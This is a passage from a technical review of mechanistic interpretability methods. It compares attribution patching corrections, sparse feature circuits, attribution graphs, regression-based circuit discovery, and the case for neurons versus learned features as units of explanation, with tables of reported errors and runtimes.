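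| a from 10 to 0 | −0.005 | −0.03 | −4.51 | −5.00 | 5.0 |
| a from 0 to 10 | +25.00 | +25.00 | +5.51 | +5.00 | 0 |

For the patch from 10 to 0, the reliability score correctly flags the saturated estimate, but one step hardly improves it because the sigmoid's second derivative is also close to zero at 10. Five steps recover 90% of the effect. For the patch from 0 to 10, the reliability score is zero even though the estimate is five times too large. The sigmoid's slope peaks at 0, so its second derivative there is zero, the quadratic term vanishes, and all the error is in the remainder.

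*When Attribution Patching Lies* tests the corrections on attention heads. It takes the five heads with the largest true effects, averages the errors in their estimates, and divides by the range of true effects across all heads. These are some of the results:

| Model and task | Gradient | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
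| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that one step overshoots and more than doubles the error. Five steps do slightly better than the gradient.

The results on factual recall are harder to explain. Both the multi-step correction and integrated gradients for one head at a time should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. Instead, they converge to almost the same wrong value in the smaller Gemma-2-2B, with errors of 40.7% and 40.6%, and their errors in Qwen2.5-1.5B are 32.1% and 32.0%. Missed curvature seems unlikely to explain such close agreement. The gradient methods and the patching experiment may correspond to slightly different interventions, or the score may change very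 abruptly somewhere along the path. The paper doesn't settle which, so the correction is so far well supported on name completion but only weakly on factual recall.

In GPT-2, a correction can recover a false negative such as head 11 of layer 4, which detects repeated names. Its true effect on IOI is 0.77, the seventh largest, but the gradient estimate is only 0.17, which ranks it 27th. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th, and the reliability score of 1.32 clearly flags the head. On this task, the top 20 heads by gradient estimate already included 19 of the true top 20, and the correction added the last one. The correction changes the overall ranking very little and helps mostly near the cut-off, where a shift of a few places can determine whether a head enters the circuit.

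### Screening, flagging and fixing

The paper recommends scoring every component with the gradient, flagging those with a high reliability score, and correcting only the flagged ones. For GPT-2 on IOI, it reports that a threshold of 0.1 gives 97% of the benefit of correcting every component with 28% of the computation.

That saving is hard to realise with a one-step correction, because the reliability score already contains that correction, ½ δᵀHδ. After computing a component's score, one only has to add the term. Flagging saves compute if the correction takes more computation, as a five-step correction or an exact measurement does.

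The flags are also fairly imprecise. Among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. In a broader set of tests, the same threshold flagged between 7% and 19% of components in three models, and correcting their estimates reduced the median error by only 10% to 30%. Correcting every estimate reduced the median error by 72% to 90% for attention heads.

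The theoretical limit on the remainder isn't a firm guarantee either, because it depends on how quickly the Hessian changes along the patch, which the paper estimates from three points. The estimated limit held for 82% of head and prompt combinations in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

### Learning the errors from exact measurements

A different approach is to measure some of the errors and look for patterns. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found two. On a single prompt, the errors for different components tend to have the same sign. Across prompts for one task, each component tends to have a similar error each time. Their method, Guided-AP, uses both patterns. It measures a set of components exactly and estimates the rest as

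> estimate = gradient estimate + learned correction

For a single prompt, Guided-AP spends 256 exact measurements on each layer:

1. Sort the components by the size of their gradient estimates and divide them into eight equal groups.
2. Measure 64 components, drawn equally from the eight groups, and record the error of each gradient estimate.
3. Take the median of the 64 errors.
4. Use the other 192 measurements on the largest remaining gradient estimates.
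5. Add the median error to the estimate for every component that is still unmeasured.

The median matters because a few errors are very large. If five sampled errors are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 42, the median is 2 but the mean is 10, and correcting by the mean would make most estimates worse.

The sample also has to be representative. Zhang and colleagues tried learning the correction from the components that the researcher verifies anyway, those with the largest estimates, instead of from the 64. On Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, this nearly doubled the total error on two of three tasks. The components with the largest estimates are unlike the thousands that need correcting.

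Guided-AP with the representative sample had a lower average error than spending the same computing time on verifying more of the top components. In Gemma-2-9B, the error was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject-verb agreement. In Qwen3-32B, where 256 measurements cover 1% of the 25,600 neurons in a layer, it was 14% to 18% lower, and verification alone took 6 to 15 times as long to reach the same accuracy. The Qwen3-32B results are based on only 10, 31 and 40 prompts for the three tasks.

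A rounding error in the unpatched run's score would produce this kind of shared error, because it would shift every measured effect by the same amount. But when Zhang and colleagues computed the final scores in higher precision and refitted the correction, the reductions on Gemma were still 16% to 25%.

The practical gain is small, though, for anyone looking for the few components that matter. On Gemma, both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP improves the estimates of the thousands of small effects, but these were already fairly good, since the summed errors of the uncorrected gradient estimates were less than 2% of the summed effects. More accurate estimates of the small effects would help researchers judge how much a behaviour depends on them in total, and so how far the sparsity assumption holds.

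### When earlier prompts pay for later ones

Because of the second pattern, a researcher can measure errors on one set of prompts and use them to correct estimates on others. For each attention head, Zhang and colleagues average the errors they measured on 50 calibration prompts and add that average to the head's average gradient estimate on new prompts. They made 1,600 exact measurements per task, all on the calibration prompts.

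On factual recall, correcting the gradient scores with measured effects reduced the error in average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. The measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, so a small share of heads must have caused most of the error. Using the same 1,600 measurements to estimate the average effects directly gave 6 to 15 times more error than using them to correct the gradient. The gradient's errors vary less from prompt to prompt than the effects do, so a few measurements estimate them more accurately.

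On IOI, the same procedure made the average effects in Qwen2.5-7B 52% less accurate. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. Guided-AP measured a head on the prompts where its gradient estimates were largest, and the errors there may not be typical. The procedure had no clear benefit on subject-verb agreement.

Calibration also takes time, including the time to fit and load the model. Where correcting the averages helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it would make up for that time after about 500 to 2,700 prompts. For analyses with fewer prompts, a researcher would do better to verify more components directly.

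They also tried using the learned errors to choose which heads to verify on each new prompt. With 16 checks per prompt over a projected 10,000 prompts, this reduced the error by 12% on IOI in Qwen3-8B but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B. Where it helped, it would take between 1,900 and 24,000 prompts to break even. Choosing which heads to verify requires only the likely size of each error, while correcting an estimate also requires the sign, so a head whose error is large but alternates in sign is worth verifying even though its estimate is hard to correct.

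### Is a correction cheaper than a measurement?

The two 2026 papers share two authors but reach quite different conclusions about the second-order correction. *When Attribution Patching Lies* presents it as the only such correction practical for models with 8 billion parameters or more, based mainly on a comparison with integrated gradients. Zhang and colleagues compare it with simply patching the component. The table gives the total error as a share of the total effect, and the time per layer, for 30 prompts per task in Gemma-2-9B.

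| Method | IOI error | Seconds | Agreement error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.40% | 0.3 |
| Verify the top components | 1.29% | 2.6 | 0.91% | 1.7 |
| AtP\*, then verify | 1.29% | 3.5 | 0.90% | 2.6 |
| One-step correction of 256 | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.03% | 18.8 |
| Five-step correction of 256 | 1.31% | 169 | 0.93% | 170 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 0.72% | 1.6 |
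| Patch every neuron | 0 | 125 | 0 | 69 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. No correction can be more accurate than measuring the same components exactly, so exact measurement was bound to do at least as well on accuracy, and the times are more informative. An exact measurement takes one forward pass, while a Hessian-vector product takes a forward pass and two backward passes. In Qwen3-8B, one product took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because the measurements ran in batches of 16 and the products ran one at a time.

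*When Attribution Patching Lies* describes a way round this, which is to put the changes for all components into one product and read off each component's share. But the share for component i is then

> δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ + the sum of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ over every other component j

The correction needs only the part before the plus sign. The rest describes how component i interacts with all the others, and it can be much larger. For the median head in Qwen3-8B on IOI, Zhang and colleagues found that the interaction terms had a combined size (the square root of the sum of their squares) 77 times that of the head's own term. Unless positive and negative interactions cancel, the batched product mostly measures these interactions.

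The accurate results for Llama-3.1-8B therefore probably come from computing a separate product for each head. Patching every head would then have been faster and exact, and it was necessary anyway to find the true effects.

A sound way to share products between components is to give each component's change a random sign, repeat this several times and average the results, so that the interactions cancel on average. Zhang and colleagues used eight such products per calibration prompt to learn which heads to verify. With 128 checks per prompt over 10,000 prompts, this reduced the error on factual recall by 31% to 35%, whereas learning from exact measurements had made almost no difference.

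### Local saturation, downstream curvature or recurring bias

*When Attribution Patching Lies* argues that most of the error comes from the rest of the network rather than the non-linear function next to the patched component, so local repairs such as AtP\* can't be enough. It reports that the curvature of the whole network is 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and that the two are almost uncorrelated. Correcting neuron scores using local curvature alone gave errors above 750%.

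The 750% figure is weak evidence. The local formula being tested is ½f″(z)δ², where f is the neuron's activation function and z is its input. By the chain rule, the local contribution to the score's curvature is f″(z) multiplied by the slope of the score with respect to the neuron's output. The formula leaves out that slope, so it should fail even if the error were entirely local.

The paper's own measurements suggest that the error for neurons is mostly local. In Pythia-410M, the median error of the gradient estimate is 35% for a neuron's input and 4% for its output, and only the activation function lies between the two. Patching the input has the same effect on the model as patching the output, so a researcher can avoid most of the error by scoring the output, as Kramár and colleagues do. This takes no extra compute and is more accurate than the second-order correction for inputs, which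 leaves an error of 12%.

No such shortcut exists for the output of an attention head, because the curvature lies in later layers. The second-order correction reduced the median error for heads in Pythia-410M from 4.4% to 1.0%, compared with 2.9% for AtP\*. This isn't a fair test of AtP\*, because the comparison used head outputs, while the query-key fix corrects the scores of queries and keys, where Kramár and colleagues found many of the worst misses. The paper also reimplemented GradDrop, but it describes gradients disappearing for components whose activation region changes, whereas the original method blocks whole layers.

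Guided-AP can correct an error whatever its cause, such as saturation or curvature, provided the error is similar across components or prompts. When the calibration prompts were split into two halves, a head's average error on one half correlated with its average error on the other at 0.57 to 0.81. A good deal of the error therefore doesn't repeat, and only an exact measurement can remove that part.

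### Joint effects

All these corrections aim at the effect of patching one component alone. For redundant heads, that effect is itself misleading. In the Möbius form, where r is 1 for a removed head, the score for the redundant heads A and B was

> 40 − 40 r_A r_B

With both heads present, each has a slope of zero and a second derivative of zero. AtP\*, the second-order correction and Guided-AP would all estimate an effect of zero for each head, and exact verification would confirm it, even though removing both heads causes a 40-point drop.

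The missing information is in the cross term, the second derivative with respect to r_A and r_B together, which is −40. Computing the cross terms for all pairs of n components takes only n Hessian-vector products, because a product with only head A's change gives A's cross terms with every other head at once. *When Attribution Patching Lies* leaves these terms out and overestimates the number of products needed, putting it on the order of n². At the 0.13 seconds per product that Zhang and colleagues measured, the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B would take about two and a half minutes per prompt. A researcher could then patch the most promising pairs together to verify them.

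This would find only backups whose interaction with the main head can be measured in the model's normal state. If a backup head is so inactive that small changes to the main head don't affect it, the cross term will be close to zero, just as the gradient is for a saturated attention weight. Finding that pair still requires removing both heads in the same run.

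## Attribution to learned features and single neurons

Attribution patching can score every neuron in a model at once, but the resulting ranking is hard to use if nobody can tell what the neurons represent. The ranking may also be much longer than a ranking of concepts, since a network can spread one concept over hundreds of neurons.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, as one in an early image model did to cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. (As *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, polysemanticity is something researchers observe, superposition is one theory of its cause, and neurons can be polysemantic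 for other reasons.)

Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose that three concepts produce these activations:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect a concept, later layers can multiply the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row and add the results, ignoring negative totals. When only A is present, the total is 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C, so the network detects A alone. When A and B are both present, the activations are 0.5 and 0.87, and the totals for A and B are both 0.5. The overlap halves both signals, so superposition works well only if few concepts are present at once.

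Ablating neuron 1 removes A completely and weakens B and C by a quarter. Attribution to neurons would therefore implicate neuron 1 in any behaviour that involves A, B or C.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on a model's activations to undo this overlap. It converts an activation vector h into a much longer list of features z, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild h:

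> z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)
>
> ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a non-linear function, and the W's and b's are numbers the autoencoder learns. Training minimises the squared gap between h and ĥ, plus a penalty for active features. In the example, a perfect autoencoder would turn the two neurons into three features, one per concept.

This can shorten the answer, but it lengthens the list of candidates. GPT-2 Small has 768 numbers in its residual stream, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoders for it that have 32,768 features per layer. That makes 393,216 features over 12 layers, with about a billion possible connections between any two adjacent layers.

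The rebuilt vector also differs from the original. In 2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit needs autoencoders at several layers, which can make the predictions even worse.

MLPs cause a further difficulty. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) note in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an autoencoder feature is typically a combination of a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linearity. Tracing one feature through an MLP means accounting for all of them. A transcoder avoids this by predicting the MLP's output from its input through a layer of sparse features, which researchers can trace without analysing the neurons.

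### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits from autoencoder features because they considered heads and neurons too polysemantic for many practical uses. They score features with integrated gradients, as EAP-IG does for edges, but they blend the feature's activations on the two prompts rather than blending the prompts themselves. The circuit can also include an error node, which represents the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

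They test a circuit's faithfulness by giving everything outside it its average value, instead of its value on x′ as Hanna and colleagues do. They also test completeness, which measures how well the model performs when the *circuit* has its average values and the rest is intact:

> completeness = (score without the circuit − score with everything ablated) / (full score − score with everything ablated)

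A complete circuit scores 0, because the rest of the network cannot do the task without it. For the redundant heads A and B, a circuit with only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But B still produces all 40 points when A is removed, so completeness is also 1, the worst possible score, which shows that the circuit leaves out a backup head.

Marks and colleagues also used features to correct a biased classifier, with a procedure called SHIFT. The classifier predicts a person's profession from a biography, but gender perfectly predicts profession in its training data, so it can rely on gender instead. A human inspects the features that affect the prediction, picks out those related to gender, and ablates them. When Yin and colleagues ran SHIFT on Pythia-70M, ablating the 49 selected features raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 62% to 89%. Retraining the classifier without those features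 raised it to 93%. Choosing what to ablate would be much harder with neurons that each respond to gender and several other things.

### Attribution graphs

A sparse feature circuit describes a task, such as subject–verb agreement. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, instead draw a graph for one prompt at a time. They applied this to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic:

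1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones.
2. Substitute the transcoder for the model's MLPs. The result is the replacement model.
3. Run the original model on the chosen prompt. Freeze the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from that run, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output.
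4. Calculate the effect of every active feature on every later one.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and edges that most influence the answer.

Freezing makes the fourth step simple. The only remaining non-linearities are in the features themselves, so features affect one another along straight lines:

> edge from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight sums every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. A feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. If an earlier feature contributes 3, a word in the prompt −1 and an error node 0.5, the input is 2.5. Attribution patching uses a slope to approximate a curve, but here the slope is exact because the researchers have made every route linear.

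Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges into each node and scale them to sum to 1. They call the resulting table A and calculate

> influence = A + A² + A³ + …

A contains direct influence, A² contains influence through one intermediate node, and so on. If a feature accounts for half of the input to the answer, and an earlier feature accounts for 40% of the input to that feature, the earlier feature has an influence of 0.2 on the answer by this route. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. This can still leave hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which people then group by hand.

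One of their examples is the sum 36 + 59 in Haiku. In the graph, one pathway works out the final digit from 6 and 9, others estimate the size of the answer, and together they give 95. When the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 for the final digit and left the tens digit unchanged. The experiment supports the separate pathways but not every detail of this explanation, since reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92.

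### How much of the model the graphs cover

The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. The research model's replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test prompts excluded cases where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so they were harder than ordinary text. *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports similar figures for the company's own transcoder, with 79 active features and a 59% match.

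The corrections in step 3 make the graph's output match the original exactly, but they don't explain anything. An error node has no incoming edges, so influence can't be traced back past one. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the important nodes' input that doesn't come from error nodes. Higher is better, and the score is unrelated to the completeness test for circuits. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt.

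For one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 and 0.61, while a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. The second score is probably lower with separate transcoders mainly because the paths are longer. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If a fifth of the influence at each step comes from errors, 64% of the influence is free of errors after two steps and 41% after four.

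However, shorter paths can misrepresent the model. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders showed seven successive Copenhagen features, each activating the next, with Denmark features reinforcing them. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed the Copenhagen features into the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but if the original model reinforces the concept step by step, the graph omits that mechanism.

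Interventions give mixed support. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When the researchers perturbed the frozen model and the original in the same way, the changes one layer later were fairly similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew with every layer after that.

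The graph's largest omission is why attention heads attend to particular tokens. It shows only what information a head moved from one token to another. In the example "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by directing attention. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so they can't detect such effects either.

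A graph is also slow to interpret and often uninformative. According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, interpretation takes a few hours per prompt, even for prompts with only tens of words. Knowledge Atlas's notes on the paper report that about 25% of prompts yield satisfying insight, so a successful case study is weak evidence of what the next graph will show. Researchers at five organisations have still replicated and extended the method, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath discuss.

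### Regression without interventions

CircuitLasso, the method that Yin and colleagues propose, avoids gradients as well as interventions. It runs the model once on each prompt, records the activations, and uses the Lasso to predict later activations from earlier ones:

> Â = the A that minimises ‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

X has a row for each component and a column for each prompt. A non-zero entry in row i and column j of A represents an edge from component i to component j, and edges can only run from earlier to later components. The predictors are ordinary activations, recorded without removing anything, whereas those in Bair and colleagues' regression indicated which heads the researchers had removed.

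Yin and colleagues tested it on InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits. They used 16 synthetic cases and one model that performs the name-completion task (IOI). The distance in the table is the number of edges by which a proposed circuit differs from the true one.

| Method | Distance, 16 synthetic cases | Distance, all 17 | Runtime per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.08 | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
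| EAP-IG | 2.19 | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso | 2.35 | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, non-linear version | 2.06 | 2.84 | About 60 seconds |

CircuitLasso is about as accurate as EAP-IG and takes a third of the time, but neither is very accurate. The true circuits in the synthetic cases have only 3.3 edges on average, so an empty circuit would have an average distance of 3.3. CircuitLasso misses 1.9 of those edges and adds 0.4 false ones, while EAP-IG misses 1.65 and adds 0.5. Judging from the averages, both methods had distances of around 16 on IOI, compared with 12 for plain EAP.

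Yin and colleagues then applied CircuitLasso to GPT-2 Small's learned features, using 8,551 sentences from a test of grammatical judgement. The regression predicts each feature from the 32,768 in the previous layer, so it has almost four times as many unknowns as sentences and depends heavily on the sparsity assumption. They also averaged each feature over all the words in a sentence, which discards where in the sentence it was active.

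Some of the resulting edges look plausible, such as one from "hunger/thirst" to "eat". Others don't, such as one from a feature for eating food to a feature for hunger in the next layer, and one connecting "hunger/thirst" to words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call the "-self" edge a spurious correlation, probably caused by concepts that often occur together in the data.

Such edges can appear when two features share a cause. Suppose a word activates feature Z, and Z separately activates X in the next layer and Y in the layer after that. X and Y always rise and fall together, so a regression that leaves out Z will produce an edge from X to Y, although ablating X would have no effect on Y. Including Z may not help, because if X always equals Z, an edge from either fits the data equally well, and only an intervention can show which is correct. The order of the layers rules out Y causing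 X, but it doesn't rule out something else causing both.

Yin and colleagues accept this and describe the output as a map of dependencies whose edge weights are not exact causal effects. In feature-ablation tests of faithfulness and completeness, their circuits did about as well as SHIFT's. This is evidence that the selected features matter, but it doesn't confirm each edge. Researchers could sensibly use CircuitLasso to propose edges and then verify them.

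Yin and colleagues traced circuits through several layers of features only in GPT-2 Small. In the largest model they tested, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2-9B, they used the features of a single layer. For the biography task, they ranked these features by how well each predicted the classifier's answer, picked out by hand the ones related to gender, and zeroed them. This took 107 seconds and gave an accuracy of 82%, compared with 908 seconds and 77% for SHIFT. After retraining, the accuracy was 97%, compared with 96% for SHIFT.

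### The case for returning to neurons

Learned features introduce reconstruction errors and require training another model. They can also divide concepts in odd ways, for instance by splitting one concept into several narrower features. These problems are harder to accept because several studies from 2026 suggest that single neurons can also be useful for attribution.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons were wrong to score the entries of the MLP's output vector, because each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. They instead scored the neurons' own activations in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four subject–verb agreement tasks, with 300 prompt pairs to find each circuit and 40 others to test it.

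The resulting circuits were about 100 times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, though somewhat larger than those built from autoencoder features. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons then gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

This is good evidence that neurons can form small circuits, but the 200 neurons explain only the contrast between singular and plural. Every other neuron keeps its average value during the test, so the rest of the model can still provide much of the information needed to predict a verb at all.

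The connections between neurons are also much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness, which makes a graph too large to read without grouping its parts.

They then repeated a case from an Anthropic study that used attribution graphs on Haiku. The question is what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, and answering it takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. After the researchers had excluded 12 neurons by hand, the method found 257 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital", that match the groups in the Anthropic study. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of one "say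 a capital" neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

These interventions show that the selected neurons affect the answer in the expected way. They don't show that the 23 fully explain it, since the explanation leaves out most of the 257, and changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer.

### What a neuron contributes

A small circuit is of limited use if its neurons are uninterpretable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that most neurons are interpretable and that superposition was the wrong explanation for those that seemed uninterpretable. In 2019 Cammarata helped find an image-model circuit in which a car feature appeared to spread over unrelated dog neurons, and researchers came to cite it as evidence of superposition. The essay reports that no later neuron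 recovers the car from that combination. It also reports that ordinary architecture improvements, with the same size and training data, made 99% to 100% of the neurons in that model's last layer easy to interpret.

For language models, the essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each one a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Two 2023 studies had found almost nothing interpretable in neurons, and one put the interpretable share at about 1.7%.

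The new percentages depend heavily on definitions. Cammarata notes that they change with how weak activations are treated and what counts as one concept. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata counts this as one concept with offshoots, but a stricter observer might count several. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* notes that researchers use different tests for whether a unit has a single meaning, such as whether it responds to similar inputs or plays one causal role, and that the same unit can pass one test and fail another.

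*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical study from Goodfire (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), tests more specific claims on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Ablating the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the chosen experts raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%. The remaining neurons' strong activations mostly had one causal role, or one that greatly outweighed the rest.

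AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons based on experiments. A judge model that saw only a description predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, which is easier to rule out than a near miss. In a stricter test, simulating each activation from the description achieved 73% of the maximum possible repair of the damage from ablating the neuron, and only where activations were high.

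*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) offers a different reason why neurons look confusing. Earlier work mostly described the inputs that make a neuron fire, while this paper also examines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. For example, neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on prompts about a password-cracking program and about the author of a Gospel. These inputs have nothing in common, but the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John".

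In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron can still respond to many things, since this result concerns only what it contributes on a given occasion. That is often more useful for attribution, because researchers usually want to know what a component did on a particular prompt. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when the researchers moved them to most other layers.

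*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap) reports that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model with the neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods.

### The case for learned features

The 2.9% rise in loss may make neurons look sparser than they are in other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token.

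| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed for each token fell with model size in all four families, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so larger models needed more neurons for each token. Goodfire's model also has an expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. If that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, instead of 7.8%.

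These counts are consistent with the 200-neuron circuits, because the agreement circuits explain one difference between two sentences, while predicting text in general requires everything the model knows about a sentence. But the counts suggest that an account of a model's whole computation on one token would involve an enormous number of neurons. As Bushnaq argued about autoencoders, a small rise in loss can correspond to a large loss of capability, so 2.9% may represent a larger loss of capability than it appears to.

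A cross-layer transcoder describes each token with about a hundred features, but with larger errors. The replacement model's output for the 18-layer network differed from the original's on half of the test prompts. Some of the difference in sparsity therefore comes from what the features leave out, and comparing 88 features with 286,000 neurons is fair only if both reproduce the model equally well.

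Ameisen and colleagues found that, on one model, cross-layer and single-layer transcoders both did substantially better than neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and automated ratings of interpretability. But they selected neurons by whether their activation passed a threshold, and an active neuron may have no effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by attribution, which is fairer to neurons, but compared them with autoencoders, not transcoders.

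Neuron studies also explain strong activations much better than weak ones. Tigges and colleagues find that descriptions become less precise as activations get weaker. Thousands of weak contributions could still add up on a particular prompt. Shone and Dunlap find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons generally represent related concepts, so the mechanism may be understandable even though it involves many components. A learned feature that combined them would be a more compact explanation if it had the same effect on the model.

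The evidence from older image models is less clear. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, neurons were less complete and less interpretable than principal components, the directions in which activations vary most. This may partly reflect AlexNet's architecture, since Cammarata found that changing only the architecture of another early image model made its neurons much easier to interpret.

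For a narrow behaviour with good prompt pairs, neurons are now a reasonable place to start, because they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error. Learned features are more attractive when there are too many neurons to group by hand, provided the error nodes account for little of the model's answer. To settle which unit gives sparser explanations, researchers would need to apply the same attribution method to neurons and transcoder features in one model, then compare how many nodes and edges each needs to reach the same faithfulness and completeness.

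## Splitting weights into sparse parts and training sparse models

Neurons and learned features both describe activations, which are what a model's weights produce on a given input. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights of a trained model into a sum of parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input. Other researchers create the sparsity that the methods described so far had to assume, either by training a model to be sparse from the start or by adjusting a trained model until it is sparse.

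### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The three concepts that shared two neurons make a good example. Suppose a small network squeezes an input x of three numbers, one per concept, into the two neurons and then rebuilds it:

> output = ReLU(WᵀWx)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W contains one concept's two activations, which are (1, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.87) for B and (−0.5, −0.87) for C. When only A is present, x is (1, 0, 0) and the output is ReLU(1, −0.5, −0.5), which equals (1, 0, 0).

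We can split W into three matrices that each keep one column and have zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, and A's matrix alone also gives the output (1, 0, 0). So one of the three parts is enough on this input, even though neuron 1 is involved in all three concepts.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a method for finding such parts, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each part is a list of numbers as long as the model's full list of weights, so a part can extend over many neurons and layers. Training the parts works as follows:

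1. Run the original model on some inputs, then do a backward pass to get the gradient of the output with respect to every weight.
2. Use the gradient to estimate how much each part contributes to the output on each input.
3. Add up only the k parts with the largest estimates, and run the network with that sum as its weights.
4. Adjust the parts to reduce three losses, and repeat with new inputs.

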